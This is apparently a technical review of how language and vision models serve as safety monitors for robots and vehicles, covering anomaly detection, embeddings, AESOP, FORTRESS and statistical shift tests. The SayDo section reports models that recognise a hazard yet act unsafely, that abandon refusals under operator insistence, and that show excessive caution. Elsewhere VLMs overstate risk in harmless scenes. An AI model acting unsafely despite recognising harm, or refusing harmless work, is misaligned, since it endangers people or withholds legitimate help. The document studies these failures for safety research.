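The models were more useful when the researchers treated a verdict of "potentially unsafe" as a warning. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, and the two best combinations gave some warning before 84 of them. Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as actionable only if it left enough time to react and brake but came no more than a few seconds earlier than necessary, since a much earlier warning might have been about something else. With a limit of five seconds, the best combination gave 19 actionable warnings, 49 that were too early and 11 that were too late, and it missed seven events.

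These models were small and had no training for the task, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest systems would perform. The results also concern distance alone, so a robot on a slippery floor with nobody nearby would count as safe.

### When the description omits the hazard

Many failures start in the scene description given to the LLM, before it does any reasoning. If an object detector lists only "floor" and "wall", an LLM can't infer that a glass door blocks the corridor. In the 2023 driving tests, OWL-ViT often described real signs as "on a billboard" when there was no billboard, possibly because of the simulator's lighting. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the detector's output with correct descriptions, the monitor found every anomaly and the false-alarm rate fell from 22 to 8 per cent, which suggests that most of the errors in that experiment had come from the descriptions.

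Nobody can supply perfect descriptions on a real road, so the obvious remedy is to give the image directly to a VLM. This avoids the loss of detail, but the VLM can still make mistakes. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o found 18 of 19 hazards. It missed a gas cylinder partly hidden behind another object, and twice reported things that were not there, including a container of flammable liquid.

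Measurements from other sensors sometimes help. When Farooq and colleagues added motion and distance readings to 32 images, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 50 per cent of the potentially unsafe frames, up from 31 per cent, but still almost none of the unsafe ones. For some other combinations, the extra readings made no difference or lowered accuracy.

*MoRAL* (2026) gives a small driving VLM a bird's-eye view based on sensor data. The model recognised 47.8 per cent of the situations that called for emergency braking, compared with 10.8 per cent for a general VLM without that view. On average, the general model's responses were too mild and *MoRAL*'s were slightly too severe.

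### When the prompt omits the robot's abilities

Even a complete description of the scene leaves out what the robot can do. In one of the 2023 driving tests, the LLM received a correct description of a stop sign on a billboard and judged it normal because an autonomous vehicle should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. The vehicle being tested could recognise them, but it also obeyed pictures of them. Presenting the same objects to the LLM in a different order reversed its judgement.

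The prompt can describe known weaknesses, as the green balloon example does. But Elhafsi and colleagues found that the LLM tended to copy the reasoning in the prompt's examples. Without examples, its answers were more creative but less relevant and reliable. Descriptions also go out of date when someone updates the robot. The researchers suggested training the LLM on data from the particular robot, or giving it the robot's states and actions as well as its observations.

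*WAtcher* (2026) takes up that idea with a monitor called Safe-Guard, which judges an action before a robot arm carries it out. Safe-Guard receives the current camera views, the robot's state and about one second of proposed movement, and uses predicted images of what will happen next. In a test, one version detected 94 of 100 hazards and raised false alarms about 10 of 200 safe actions. Safe-Guard detected 22 of the 26 hazards that at least eight general-purpose models missed.

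Much of this improvement may come from training on examples of the robot's own hazards. On a separate set of cases, an ordinary VLM with similar training had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on hazardous and safe actions) of 89.4 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for Safe-Guard. Safe-Guard looks only about a second ahead. If everyday work resembled the safe cases in the test, a robot that proposed one movement a second would trigger about 180 false alarms an hour.

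### When the merely odd seems dangerous

In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul answered calls about fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on televisions. Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested whether vision-language models (VLMs) make similar mistakes. They created 100 pairs of similar images, one showing an emergency and the other a safe scene, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a training session with a mannequin. They asked 17 VLMs whether each image was dangerous or safe.

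The models recognised between 70 and 100 per cent of the emergencies but also called between 31 and 96 per cent of the safe scenes dangerous. GPT-4o's results imply that it called 98 of the 100 emergencies and 54 of the 100 safe scenes dangerous. Larger models were not consistently better, and a smaller test with real photographs gave a similar pattern.

In 88 to 98 per cent of the errors, the model identified the objects correctly but overstated the risk. One model warned that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard. Seven safe scenes misled all 17 models, and these more often involved misreading the image, such as taking a storm on a drive-in cinema screen or a flood on a poster for a real one, or mistaking ketchup for blood.

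Choi and colleagues told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. This reduced false alarms but made the models miss more emergencies. Changing the threshold on the models' probabilities didn't solve the problem either. Two of the models had AUROCs of about 0.72, so no threshold could cleanly separate the emergencies from the look-alikes.

A more direct remedy is to ask the model about anomaly and hazard separately. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) labelled 610 images for each property independently, so an image could be safe, anomalous, hazardous, or both anomalous and hazardous. They gave six VLMs definitions of the two terms and asked for a label for each. One prompt led the models through the questions step by step, and another included four worked examples.

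With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 recognised 97 per cent of the hazards, but only 71 per cent of the images it called hazardous were hazardous. With worked examples, it recognised 90 per cent of the hazards, and 80 per cent of the images it called hazardous were. Half of the test images were hazardous, so GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 40 per cent of the harmless images with the first prompt and 22 per cent with the second. Separate labels and examples therefore reduced the confusion but did not remove it, and the models again missed more hazards.

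Which prompt is better depends on how rare hazards are. Suppose, as before, that a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The prompt with worked examples avoids about 17 needless stops per 100 harmless scenes but misses seven more hazards per 100 hazards. It is the better choice only if harmless scenes outnumber hazards by more than about 400 to one.

VLMs may overreact partly because some objects often appear in pictures of accidents. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) attributes false alarms on construction sites to this kind of association, which can outweigh visible evidence of where things are. A robot that stopped whenever it detected a forklift, however far away, would have the same problem.

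Some models err towards too little caution. *SafeGesture* (2026) tested whether VLMs could work out what a hand gesture means for safety in a given situation. GPT-4o identified the gesture 98.4 per cent of the time but chose the right safety response only 53.3 per cent of the time, which was worse than a fixed rule that ignored the image. Its response was too weak in 20.4 per cent of cases and too strong in 2.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL's response was too weak in 1.9 per cent of cases and too strong in 33.1 per cent. Replacing one model with another could therefore make an overcautious robot stop too rarely.

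### When the answer comes too late

Even a correct verdict is useless if it comes too late to prevent an accident. In tests by Pu and colleagues, the large VLM Qwen3-Omni took an average of 6.25 seconds to answer. The delivery robot, moving at 1.5 metres a second, would travel more than nine metres in that time.

HD-Guard combines a fast model with a larger, slower one. The fast model labels each image green, yellow or red. Green lets the robot continue, red stops it at once, and yellow sends the case to the slow model for closer analysis. The fast model keeps checking images during that analysis and can still stop the robot. Other two-stage systems call their slow model only when a scene differs from the robot's past experience.

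HD-Guard's average delay was 3.10 seconds, about half that of Qwen3-Omni and almost the same as that of the fast model alone. On a scale that gives 100 points for an alarm in the best window, it scored 24.9, compared with 19.4 for Qwen3-Omni and 18.0 for the fast model. It raised early alarms in 25 per cent of videos, compared with 45 per cent for the fast model. But it missed the hazard in 32 per cent of videos, and InternVL3.5-8B scored higher, at 28.4.

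A three-second delay is still long near a moving robot. Pu and colleagues note that HD-Guard tends to flag a moment about 2.4 seconds too early, which offsets much of the delay. That helps on average, but it can't be relied on when a child steps out from behind a door. To save time, the slow model also received only the last two images, and in one case it missed a hazard because the evidence was in earlier images.

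### When a model recognises the hazard and acts anyway

Frontier models now control robots directly, which adds another way to fail. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six recent models on 11 tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hazard in the scene. In one, the robot has to pour leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover is bleach and the beaker contains acid. In another, it has to clear a knife from a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. In some tests, the model was asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in others it controlled a simulated robot arm one step at a time.

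Across the six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent in the simulator. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10 per cent in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent. All six ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more reasoning.

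In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard in its output before it acted, so poor recognition was often not the cause. Some of the models first refused, then gave in when the operator insisted without adding any information about the hazard. This happened about twice as often when they were controlling a robot as in chat.

Alt also removed the hazards, for example by replacing the knife with a wooden spoon, to test whether the safest models were simply refusing everything. These models completed many of the harmless tasks but showed signs of excessive caution. In other versions, Alt left the hazard in place but provided a safe way to do the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. Models took the safe option less often when controlling the robot than in chat.

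A separate program could pause the robot whenever the controlling model's output flags a hazard. In the tests where models acted step by step, this might have caught 55 per cent of the unsafe episodes, but it would also have paused the robot for every false alarm. In another 32 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model's output did not mention the hazard.

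## Comparing a scene with past experience before judging it

A robot can save its slow language model for scenes unlike any it has handled before. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that works this way. Several times a second, AESOP compares the current scene with a store of safe experience. If nothing in the store is similar enough, it asks an LLM whether the difference matters, and the robot keeps its escape routes open until the answer arrives.

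### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. The numbers act as coordinates in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and training places inputs with similar meanings close together. "A person is blocking the corridor" should be near "someone is standing in the way", although they share few words.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

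cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, point out that it suits image models such as CLIP because their training often relies on the same measure.

AESOP mostly embeds text. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and an embedding model turns the list into a vector. In the earlier corridor example, new lamps raised the reconstruction error more than a small obstacle did. The lamps don't change the description "corridor", but the obstacle adds an item to the list. Distances between descriptions should therefore depend much less on light and texture than distances between pixels do. Image embeddings share this advantage to a lesser degree. CLIP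 was trained to match photographs with captions, which rarely mention the exact shade of a wall, but its training doesn't force it to discard that information.

### Searching past experience

AESOP's store contains embeddings e₁, …, e_N of observations from times when the robot was safe and reliable. The score of a new embedding e is

s(e) = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ),

so it depends only on the most similar memory, and it rises as the best match gets worse. To set the threshold, engineers score each stored embedding against all the others and take a high quantile of the results, such as the 95th percentile. They have to leave each embedding out of its own comparison, because otherwise it would match itself perfectly and score −1.

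Suppose the delivery robot has three memories: an empty corridor at (1, 0), a corridor with a person at (0.8, 0.6), and a person pushing a trolley at (0.6, 0.8). The empty corridor's best match among the other two has a similarity of 0.8, so it scores −0.8. The other two match each other at 0.96, so both score −0.96. With only three scores, the 95th percentile is the highest of them, −0.8. The robot then meets three new scenes:

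| New scene | Embedding | Best similarity | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim corridor | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | −0.96 | No |
| Glass door across the corridor | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.28 | Yes |
| Wet floor | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | −0.96 | No |

The robot handles the first two scenes correctly but misses the wet floor, because "shiny floor" means nearly the same as "floor". No threshold can fix this, since the dim corridor has the same score.

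In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five most similar memories instead of one. The choice made little difference once the store covered the robot's ordinary experience well.

### Judging the unfamiliar scene

AESOP queries an LLM before treating an unfamiliar scene as a danger. The LLM receives the scene description, the robot's task and a list of possible interventions. It then either lets the robot continue or chooses an intervention, such as landing in a field. This part of AESOP builds on the 2023 monitor by Elhafsi and colleagues.

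Sinha and colleagues illustrate the need for this judgement with an air taxi about to land on a burning building. Its cameras may locate the landing pad accurately, and its controller may be able to land there. A monitor that checked only the quality of the location estimate would raise no alarm. In AESOP, the fire makes the roof unlike those in the store, and the LLM can work out that the aircraft should land elsewhere.

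### Planning while the answer is on its way

AESOP's planner allows in advance for the time the LLM takes to answer. Engineers define recovery regions, such as a spare landing site, where the robot can stay safely once it arrives. At every time step, the planner calculates a path towards the goal and a path to each of several recovery regions, all within a horizon of T steps. It imposes two conditions:

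- The path to the goal and the recovery paths begin with the same action, so the robot never takes a step that leaves it without a way to recover.
- The recovery paths are identical for K steps, where K is the longest time the LLM should need. Whichever region the LLM picks, the robot can still reach it.

Suppose the delivery robot can either stop or turn into a side corridor three metres ahead, and the LLM may need 4.3 seconds to choose. At its usual 1.5 metres a second, the robot would travel about 6.5 metres in that time and miss the turning. If it brakes to 0.6 metres a second as soon as the alarm sounds, it covers 0.42 metres while braking and 2.34 metres in the remaining 3.9 seconds. It has then travelled 2.76 metres and can still stop or turn. If the LLM dismisses the alarm, the robot speeds up again.

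Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot reaches the region the LLM chooses within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the LLM answers within K steps and that the planner's model of the robot's motion is correct. The second assumption can fail on a wet floor, where the robot may be unable to follow a path that relies on normal braking. The proof also doesn't show that the LLM will choose the right region.

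### Tests in text

The researchers first tested the comparison and the LLM separately on written descriptions of scenes. The largest set had 18,400 scenes for an air taxi, with anomalies such as a roof on fire or a large flock of birds.

With the Mistral embedding model, the comparison correctly sorted 94 per cent of these scenes into ordinary and anomalous. With MPNet, which is about 64 times smaller, it sorted 93 per cent correctly. GPT-4 reached 86 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it answered at once. But GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it had no access to the store of the robot's past experience, which covered practically every ordinary object and combination in the test. The comparison became less accurate when the store covered fewer of them, and the variety of memories mattered more than their number.

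The LLM's task was to separate hazardous anomalies from harmless ones, for example a fighter jet from a plane on a known flight path. These are the shares of each for which it chose a fallback:

| Model | Hazardous anomalies | Harmless anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
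| Llama 2 (7B), immediate answer | 52% | 46% |

On a simpler set about a warehouse robot, GPT-4 made no mistakes, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a fallback for about half of the harmless anomalies even when it reasoned step by step. All these models are old, and a current one might do better. But judging consequences took the largest model available, while a small one was enough to compare meanings.

Either the comparison or the LLM can miss a hazard. If the comparison flags 95 per cent of hazards and the LLM acts on 89 per cent of those, the robot responds to only about 85 per cent of all hazards. In return, most false alarms from the comparison briefly delay the robot instead of making it abandon its trip.

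### Tests on drones

To test the planner, the researchers simulated 500 drone flights in which a hazardous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the LLM took up to 1.5 seconds to answer. With AESOP, the drone always reached the region the LLM had chosen. An earlier planner that kept recovery paths available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 per cent of flights. A planner that looked for a recovery path only after the LLM had answered succeeded in 15 per cent. The drone received its observations as text, so the test provides little evidence about perception.

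A real drone then had to land on a red box in a cluttered room. It landed on a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and hovered in a holding area when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the comparison, and the drone slowed down, but the LLM classified the keyboard as harmless and the drone landed as planned. The stored experience already included drones on the ground, so AESOP was responding to the other drone's position, not merely its presence. These demonstrations covered only a few situations, and the researchers had set the threshold using examples of anomalies in the same room.

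Sinha and colleagues chose K, the time limit for an answer, by sending GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 queries. The average answer took 3.1 seconds and 95 per cent arrived within 4.3 seconds, which became the limit. About one answer in 20 could therefore be late. None was late in the flights, but they leave open what the robot should do if one is.

The paper reports that the comparison runs at 20 scenes a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small onboard computer. The measured times were 25 milliseconds for the object detector and 28 for MPNet, or 18.8 scenes a second. Planning took another 23 milliseconds, which brings the whole loop to 76 milliseconds, fast enough to run ten times a second. GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds to produce a single answer.

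### Tests in simulated driving

The driving tests reused the 2023 study's simulated scenes of stop signs on billboards and traffic lights on trucks. Every anomaly in these tests called for an intervention, so the tests measured how well the comparison found anomalies, not how well AESOP told hazardous ones from harmless ones. For the last two rows below, the researchers removed every route with an anomaly from the store, so the vehicle was driving on unfamiliar roads.

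| Method | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings | Correct descriptions | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings | Correct descriptions | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | Images | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, step by step | Images | 89% | 10% |
| Mistral embeddings, new routes | Correct descriptions | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP embeddings, new routes | Images | 99% | 57% |

On familiar roads, Mistral's embeddings beat GPT-4V without any step-by-step reasoning. But Mistral takes 320 milliseconds per scene on the onboard computer, so it can process only about three scenes a second. MPNet can process 20 a second, but it missed almost a third of the anomalies.

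The text embeddings also depended on descriptions that the researchers had corrected by hand. The best average accuracy was 70 per cent with the object detector's uncorrected output, which contained the same kinds of error as in the 2023 study.

On new routes, CLIP raised an alarm in more than half of the ordinary scenes. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to its mixture of visual and semantic features, which made slightly unfamiliar scenery seem anomalous. They argue that text embeddings avoid the problem because these don't respond to appearance. Their own results only partly support this, since Mistral's false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled on new routes, which contain new combinations of objects as well as new scenery.

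Text represents some hazards poorly. A weak motor, for example, changes how a crane moves but hardly changes the meaning of a sentence describing that movement. When Beddow and colleagues tested their crane monitor, AWARE, they included a version of AESOP's comparison that turned the crane's movements into text. With accurate motion tracking, its average precision was 0.47, compared with 0.93 for AWARE's learned model of the crane's dynamics. With cameras alone, it was 0.24, not far above chance.

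### Image embeddings without language

A robot without a language model would lose AESOP's text embeddings and the LLM that judges the scenes they flag, but it could still compare image embeddings. DINOv2, a widely used image model, was trained on 142 million images without captions, so its embeddings come from images alone.

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2 to divide each image into 256 patches and compare every patch with stored patches from ordinary driving. A second version first outlined each object and averaged its patches, so it compared whole objects. To set the threshold, the researchers compared each image only with images from other drives, because neighbouring images from the same drive are nearly identical and would have made the threshold too strict.

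They tested both versions frame by frame on data from the same simulator, with robots and other strange objects as a third kind of anomaly. Each cell gives the share of anomalies detected, followed by the false-alarm rate:

| Scenario | GPT-4o | DINOv2 patches | DINOv2 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on trucks | 30% / 6% | 37% / 38% | 54% / 17% |
| Stop signs on billboards | 12% / 3% | 4% / 33% | 17% / 11% |
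| Strange objects | 62% / 8% | 57% / 33% | 37% / 18% |
| All | 33% / 3% | 36% / 36% | 44% / 17% |

Comparing objects detected more anomalies than GPT-4o overall, but its false-alarm rate was almost six times as high. GPT-4o's results are also a weak baseline, because the older GPT-4V detected 97 per cent of anomalies in AESOP's driving tests when it answered immediately, with false alarms in 27 per cent of ordinary scenes. The two studies used different prompts, and such differences evidently affect results a great deal.

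Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the patch version mainly responds to visual novelty. In one scene with a Cybertruck carrying traffic lights, it flagged only the truck, because the store contained no Cybertrucks. False alarms often came from unusual buildings or clumps of vegetation. Stop signs on billboards, whose parts were all familiar, were the hardest to detect. The object version did better, but it still relied partly on language, because its outlines came from a detector trained on text as well as images.

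Other work with image embeddings doesn't try to tell the two kinds of novelty apart. Keser and colleagues deliberately use one score for new objects and for changes in weather or light. In their tests, discarding the images with the worst scores improved the accuracy of a separate network that labels the parts of a street scene. The score therefore gives some indication of where that network is likely to fail, but it doesn't distinguish fog from lost cargo. The robot monitor in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) adapts an image model to pictures from successful runs and treats any significant deviation as an anomaly.

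It is unclear how much of the gap between vision-only and language-trained models is due to language itself. In *AnomalyVFM*, Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj write that vision-only models have lagged at detecting anomalies without examples from the task at hand. They attribute this to anomaly-detection training data that lacks variety and to methods that adapt the models too superficially. If they are right, better training could narrow the gap in finding anomalies, but it wouldn't teach a model that a burning roof is a bad place to land.

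### Adding a judge to image embeddings

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) measured what that knowledge adds. Its system, FIDeL, compares a robot arm's camera images with stored demonstrations of the same task. If enough image patches look unusual for that point in the task, a VLM receives the current image, the matching demonstration image, a map of the unusual patches and a description of the task. The VLM then decides whether the robot is failing or the difference is harmless.

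In a soldering task, stray screws on the table were harmless, but a dropped soldering iron was a failure. Without the VLM, the share of ordinary frames that FIDeL correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points when harmless anomalies were counted as ordinary. With the VLM, FIDeL recognised 85.8 per cent of failures and correctly passed 74.8 per cent of other frames. The VLM filtered out many false alarms but also a few real failures.

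FIDeL tolerates changes in position and timing so that a slightly slower movement doesn't count as an anomaly. This tolerance can also make it miss a small misalignment, or a robot that presses the right buttons in the wrong order.

### Comparing a scene with named dangers

AESOP can't tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones by their distance from its stored experiences, because it stores only safe ones. A harmless keyboard and a chemical spill can be equally far from them. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) introduced a successor, FORTRESS, which adds descriptions of danger. During normal operation, a language model lists ways things could go wrong, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". FORTRESS embeds each phrase and measures how close the robot's safe experiences come to it. It judges a new scene unsafe if the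 scene is closer to one of these phrases than nearly all of the safe experiences were.

FORTRESS can flag some combinations of familiar things. For a four-legged robot in a room under construction, a ladder and a person were each safe separately, but a person on a ladder was close to "Worker Injury".

With about ten named dangers and the best embedding model for each test, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe scenes was 97 per cent for boats, 90 per cent for road vehicles and 90 per cent for the four-legged robot. When the researchers replaced the list with the single word "Safe", the results fell to between 50 and 63 per cent, where 50 is chance. This suggests that embedding models do not encode a general concept of safety that a robot could look up, although the experiment did not test AESOP, which compares scenes with many actual experiences. The choice of model also mattered,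 and the weakest of three reached only 66 per cent on the real robot.

FORTRESS also addresses a weakness in AESOP, whose recovery regions are fixed in advance and could themselves be unsafe, for example if a landing roof is on fire. FORTRESS uses a VLM to look for landing places during the flight and plans a path that stays away from the named dangers. On a drone, listing the dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model, but this happened before any alarm. After an alarm, checking a location took about 11 milliseconds and planning a path took 1.3 seconds. FORTRESS still needs a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and the researchers leave slippery surfaces and wind to future work.

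### What the comparison misses

AESOP's LLM never judges a scene that the comparison passes. In the numerical example, the wet floor resembled an empty corridor, so even a perfect LLM would not have helped. Nor would it help when a familiar scene becomes more dangerous because the robot is carrying soup instead of paper towels. Lowering the threshold sends more scenes to the LLM, but each query slows the robot down, and querying it about every scene would recreate the slow monitor that AESOP was meant to replace.

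Embeddings can also obscure small hazards. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* reports that the difference between two image embeddings grows with the amount of anomaly in the image. Suppose an image embedding were the average of 256 patches, with 255 patches of ordinary floor at (1, 0) and one patch of broken glass at (0, 1). Its cosine similarity to a clean floor would be 0.99999, even though the glass patch alone would score 0. Comparing patches separately would reveal the glass, but the method of Ronecker and colleagues then deletes small isolated regions to reduce false alarms, which could remove the glass too. Text embeddings have a similar weakness. In AESOP's driving tests, MPNet generally became less accurate as the number of objects in a scene grew.

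The store of safe experience may include hazardous scenes that the robot got through by luck. Suppose, as before, that the robot crashes on 2 per cent of its trips across a wet floor. The chance that ten crossings all end safely is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the store will probably contain ten wet floors as examples of safe experience. Even one could prevent an alarm, because AESOP's simplest score requires only one good match. Using the five best matches helps little if a single crossing supplies dozens of nearly identical frames.

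Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot could store the anomalies the LLM has classified as harmless, so that it need not query the LLM about them again. This would avoid repeated delays over harmless objects such as keyboards, but if the LLM misclassified a hazard as harmless once, the robot would stop querying the LLM about that hazard too.

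## Testing whether a shift harms performance

A robot can also judge a new condition by how well it performs under it. By this measure, dim lighting is harmless if the delivery robot still gets down the corridor without hitting anything.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They define OOD by cost instead of appearance. An environment here means everything outside the robot that affects one trial, such as a cluttered room or an object to grasp, and each trial produces a cost between 0 and 1. Let C_D(π) be the average cost of the policy π in environments from the training distribution, and C_D′(π) its average cost in the new ones. The new environments are OOD only if

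C_D′(π) > C_D(π).

Whether a shift harms performance depends, as hazardous novelty does, on the policy and on how much harm an error does. Only harms that the cost function includes are covered, and any rise in cost counts, even one that people would accept and so would not consider hazardous.

The robot has to measure how well it performed in each trial. A drone can record how close it came to an obstacle, and a robot arm can use its camera to check whether it lifted the object.

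### A bound on the ordinary cost

Engineers can't know C_D(π) exactly, because they train on a finite sample of environments. The average cost on that sample tends to underestimate C_D(π), because training fitted the policy to those environments. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") supplies a margin for this error.

Engineers start with a probability distribution over possible policies, P₀, which they choose before looking at the training data. Training changes it into a new distribution, P, that favours policies with low costs, and the robot's policy is one random draw from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

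C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m.

C_S(π) is the policy's average cost in the m training environments, and D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution. A larger move widens the margin because the policy is more likely to fit quirks of the training environments. Using more environments narrows the margin. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, it is at least 0.033. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it can raise C_S(π) slightly if that shrinks the margin by more.

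The PAC-Bayes bound above applies to the single policy that the robot uses. Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average cost of many policies drawn from P, so a robot would have to try many policies in a new building to check such a bound there.

### Comparing new costs with the bound

The robot next runs in n new environments. Let B be the upper bound on its ordinary cost, Ĉ its average cost in the new environments, and τ the excess of Ĉ over B, or zero if there is none. The test then works as follows:

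1. Suppose the new environments are no harder than the training ones. The expected cost is then at most B.
2. An average of Ĉ therefore exceeds its expected value by at least τ.
3. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its expectation, says that the probability of such an excess is at most exp(−2nτ²).

The probability of a result at least this bad, if nothing has become harder, is called the p-value. If its upper limit, exp(−2nτ²), is at or below a chosen level such as 5 per cent, the detector declares a shift. Suppose a failed trial costs 1, a successful one costs 0, and B is 0.10:

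| Failures | Excess τ | Limit on the p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 trials | 0.3 | 0.17 | Undecided |
| 8 in 20 trials | 0.3 | 0.03 | Shift |
| 7 in 10 trials | 0.6 | 0.0007 | Shift |

The first two rows have the same failure rate, but 20 trials provide stronger evidence than ten. The test is also conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. For trials that simply succeed or fail, an exact calculation gives a probability of 0.013 for four or more failures in ten, which would be low enough to declare a shift.

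A second test looks for evidence that the new environments are no harder. It declares them within-distribution if their costs are convincingly below C_S(π) − √R, a lower bound on the ordinary cost. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown". Both can't succeed at once, because the average new cost would have to be above the upper bound and below the lower one.

The reassuring verdict is hard to reach when the policy is reliable. If the lower bound is 0.05, even a perfect record falls only 0.05 below it, and for that verdict the robot would need 600 trials without a failure. "Unknown" is therefore the usual verdict for a good policy in harmless conditions, but it also covers dangers that the robot has not yet run enough trials to detect.

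The researchers' other version estimates how much the cost has risen. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′,

C_D′(π) − C_D(π) ≥ Ĉ − B − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n).

The detector declares a shift if the right-hand side is above zero. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the right-hand side is −0.10 for 4 failures in 10, 0.02 for 8 in 20, and 0.20 for 7 in 10. The last result means that the failure rate has probably risen by at least 20 percentage points.

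This version lets engineers set separate limits on false alarms and false reassurance. For a safety-critical setting, the researchers tried a limit of 90 per cent on false alarms and 10 per cent on false reassurance. The detector then declared a shift in many environments that were about as hard as the training ones, and gave the reassuring verdict only when costs were well below normal.

### Mugs, bowls and wind

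In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up 500 mugs from a square ten centimetres across. The upper bound on its failure rate was 0.10. The formula above gives a margin of at least 0.14 for 500 environments, so the researchers presumably used a tighter form of the bound, which their paper mentions as a possibility.

The researchers then spread the mugs over larger squares. The detectors declared a shift when the squares were 40 and 50 centimetres wide in simulation, and at 50 centimetres with a real arm and ten mugs. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detectors needed four attempts in simulation and three with the real arm to declare a shift.

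The second experiment used a drone that chose among recorded manoeuvres using a depth image, which shows how far away things are. Its cost rose as it came closer to an obstacle. The training environments had nine obstacles. As a harmless change, the researchers used four randomly placed obstacles, which lowered the expected cost by 0.02. They compared their task-driven detectors with two standard detectors that use the policy's output scores, one of them the simple uncertainty score common in work on classifiers. The standard detectors flagged 100 and 98.6 per cent of the test sets, which contained ten environments each, and the task-driven detectors flagged 0.1 per cent.

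That insensitivity is a drawback when a shift raises the cost only slightly. In those cases, the standard detectors flagged a larger share of the test sets.

The researchers also flew a real drone ten times in each of several conditions. Wind from a fan did not show in the depth image, so a detector that relied on the policy's outputs could not have responded to it. The task-driven detectors' confidence in a shift rose as the wind grew stronger, and they declared one at the fan's full speed, about five metres a second. The move from simulation to a real drone did not trigger an alarm by itself. When the researchers narrowed the gaps between obstacles, intending to make the task harder, the limit on the p-value was 0.19 after ten flights, so the result was "unknown".

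### The cost of finding out

The main objection is that the robot has to fail before it can detect the danger. This is acceptable if it drops a few bowls while learning that a policy doesn't work on them, but not if it collides with a few people.

Serious accidents are also rare, so the test may need many trials. Suppose the bound on the delivery robot's collision rate is 0.1 per cent and a wet floor raises the rate to 2 per cent. The Hoeffding test would typically need about 4,150 crossings, with 83 collisions, to detect the shift. An exact test could detect it much sooner, but would still need one or two collisions.

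A penalty that rises before anyone gets hurt can help. The drone's penalty counted close passes even when there was no crash. The delivery robot's could similarly count every stop that took longer than expected, which would reveal the wet floor during ordinary braking. This works only for dangers that produce near misses, which a clean glass door across the corridor does not.

Averages can also hide a hazard. Suppose the robot's ordinary failure rate is 10 per cent. In a new building it falls to 5 per cent in nine corridors but rises to 40 per cent in the tenth, which has a slippery floor. The average is 8.5 per cent, so the whole building counts as within-distribution. The robot has to decide what to do in the corridor ahead, and an average across corridors doesn't show whether that one is hazardous.

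Farid, Veer and colleagues acknowledge the main objection and suggest replacing observed costs with predicted ones.

### Predicting failure during a trial

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) took a related approach in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They ran a policy in thousands of simulated environments, recorded which runs failed, and trained a second network to predict failure from the robot's recent images. PAC-Bayes theory again provided the guarantee, this time a limit on the predictor's error rate in new environments.

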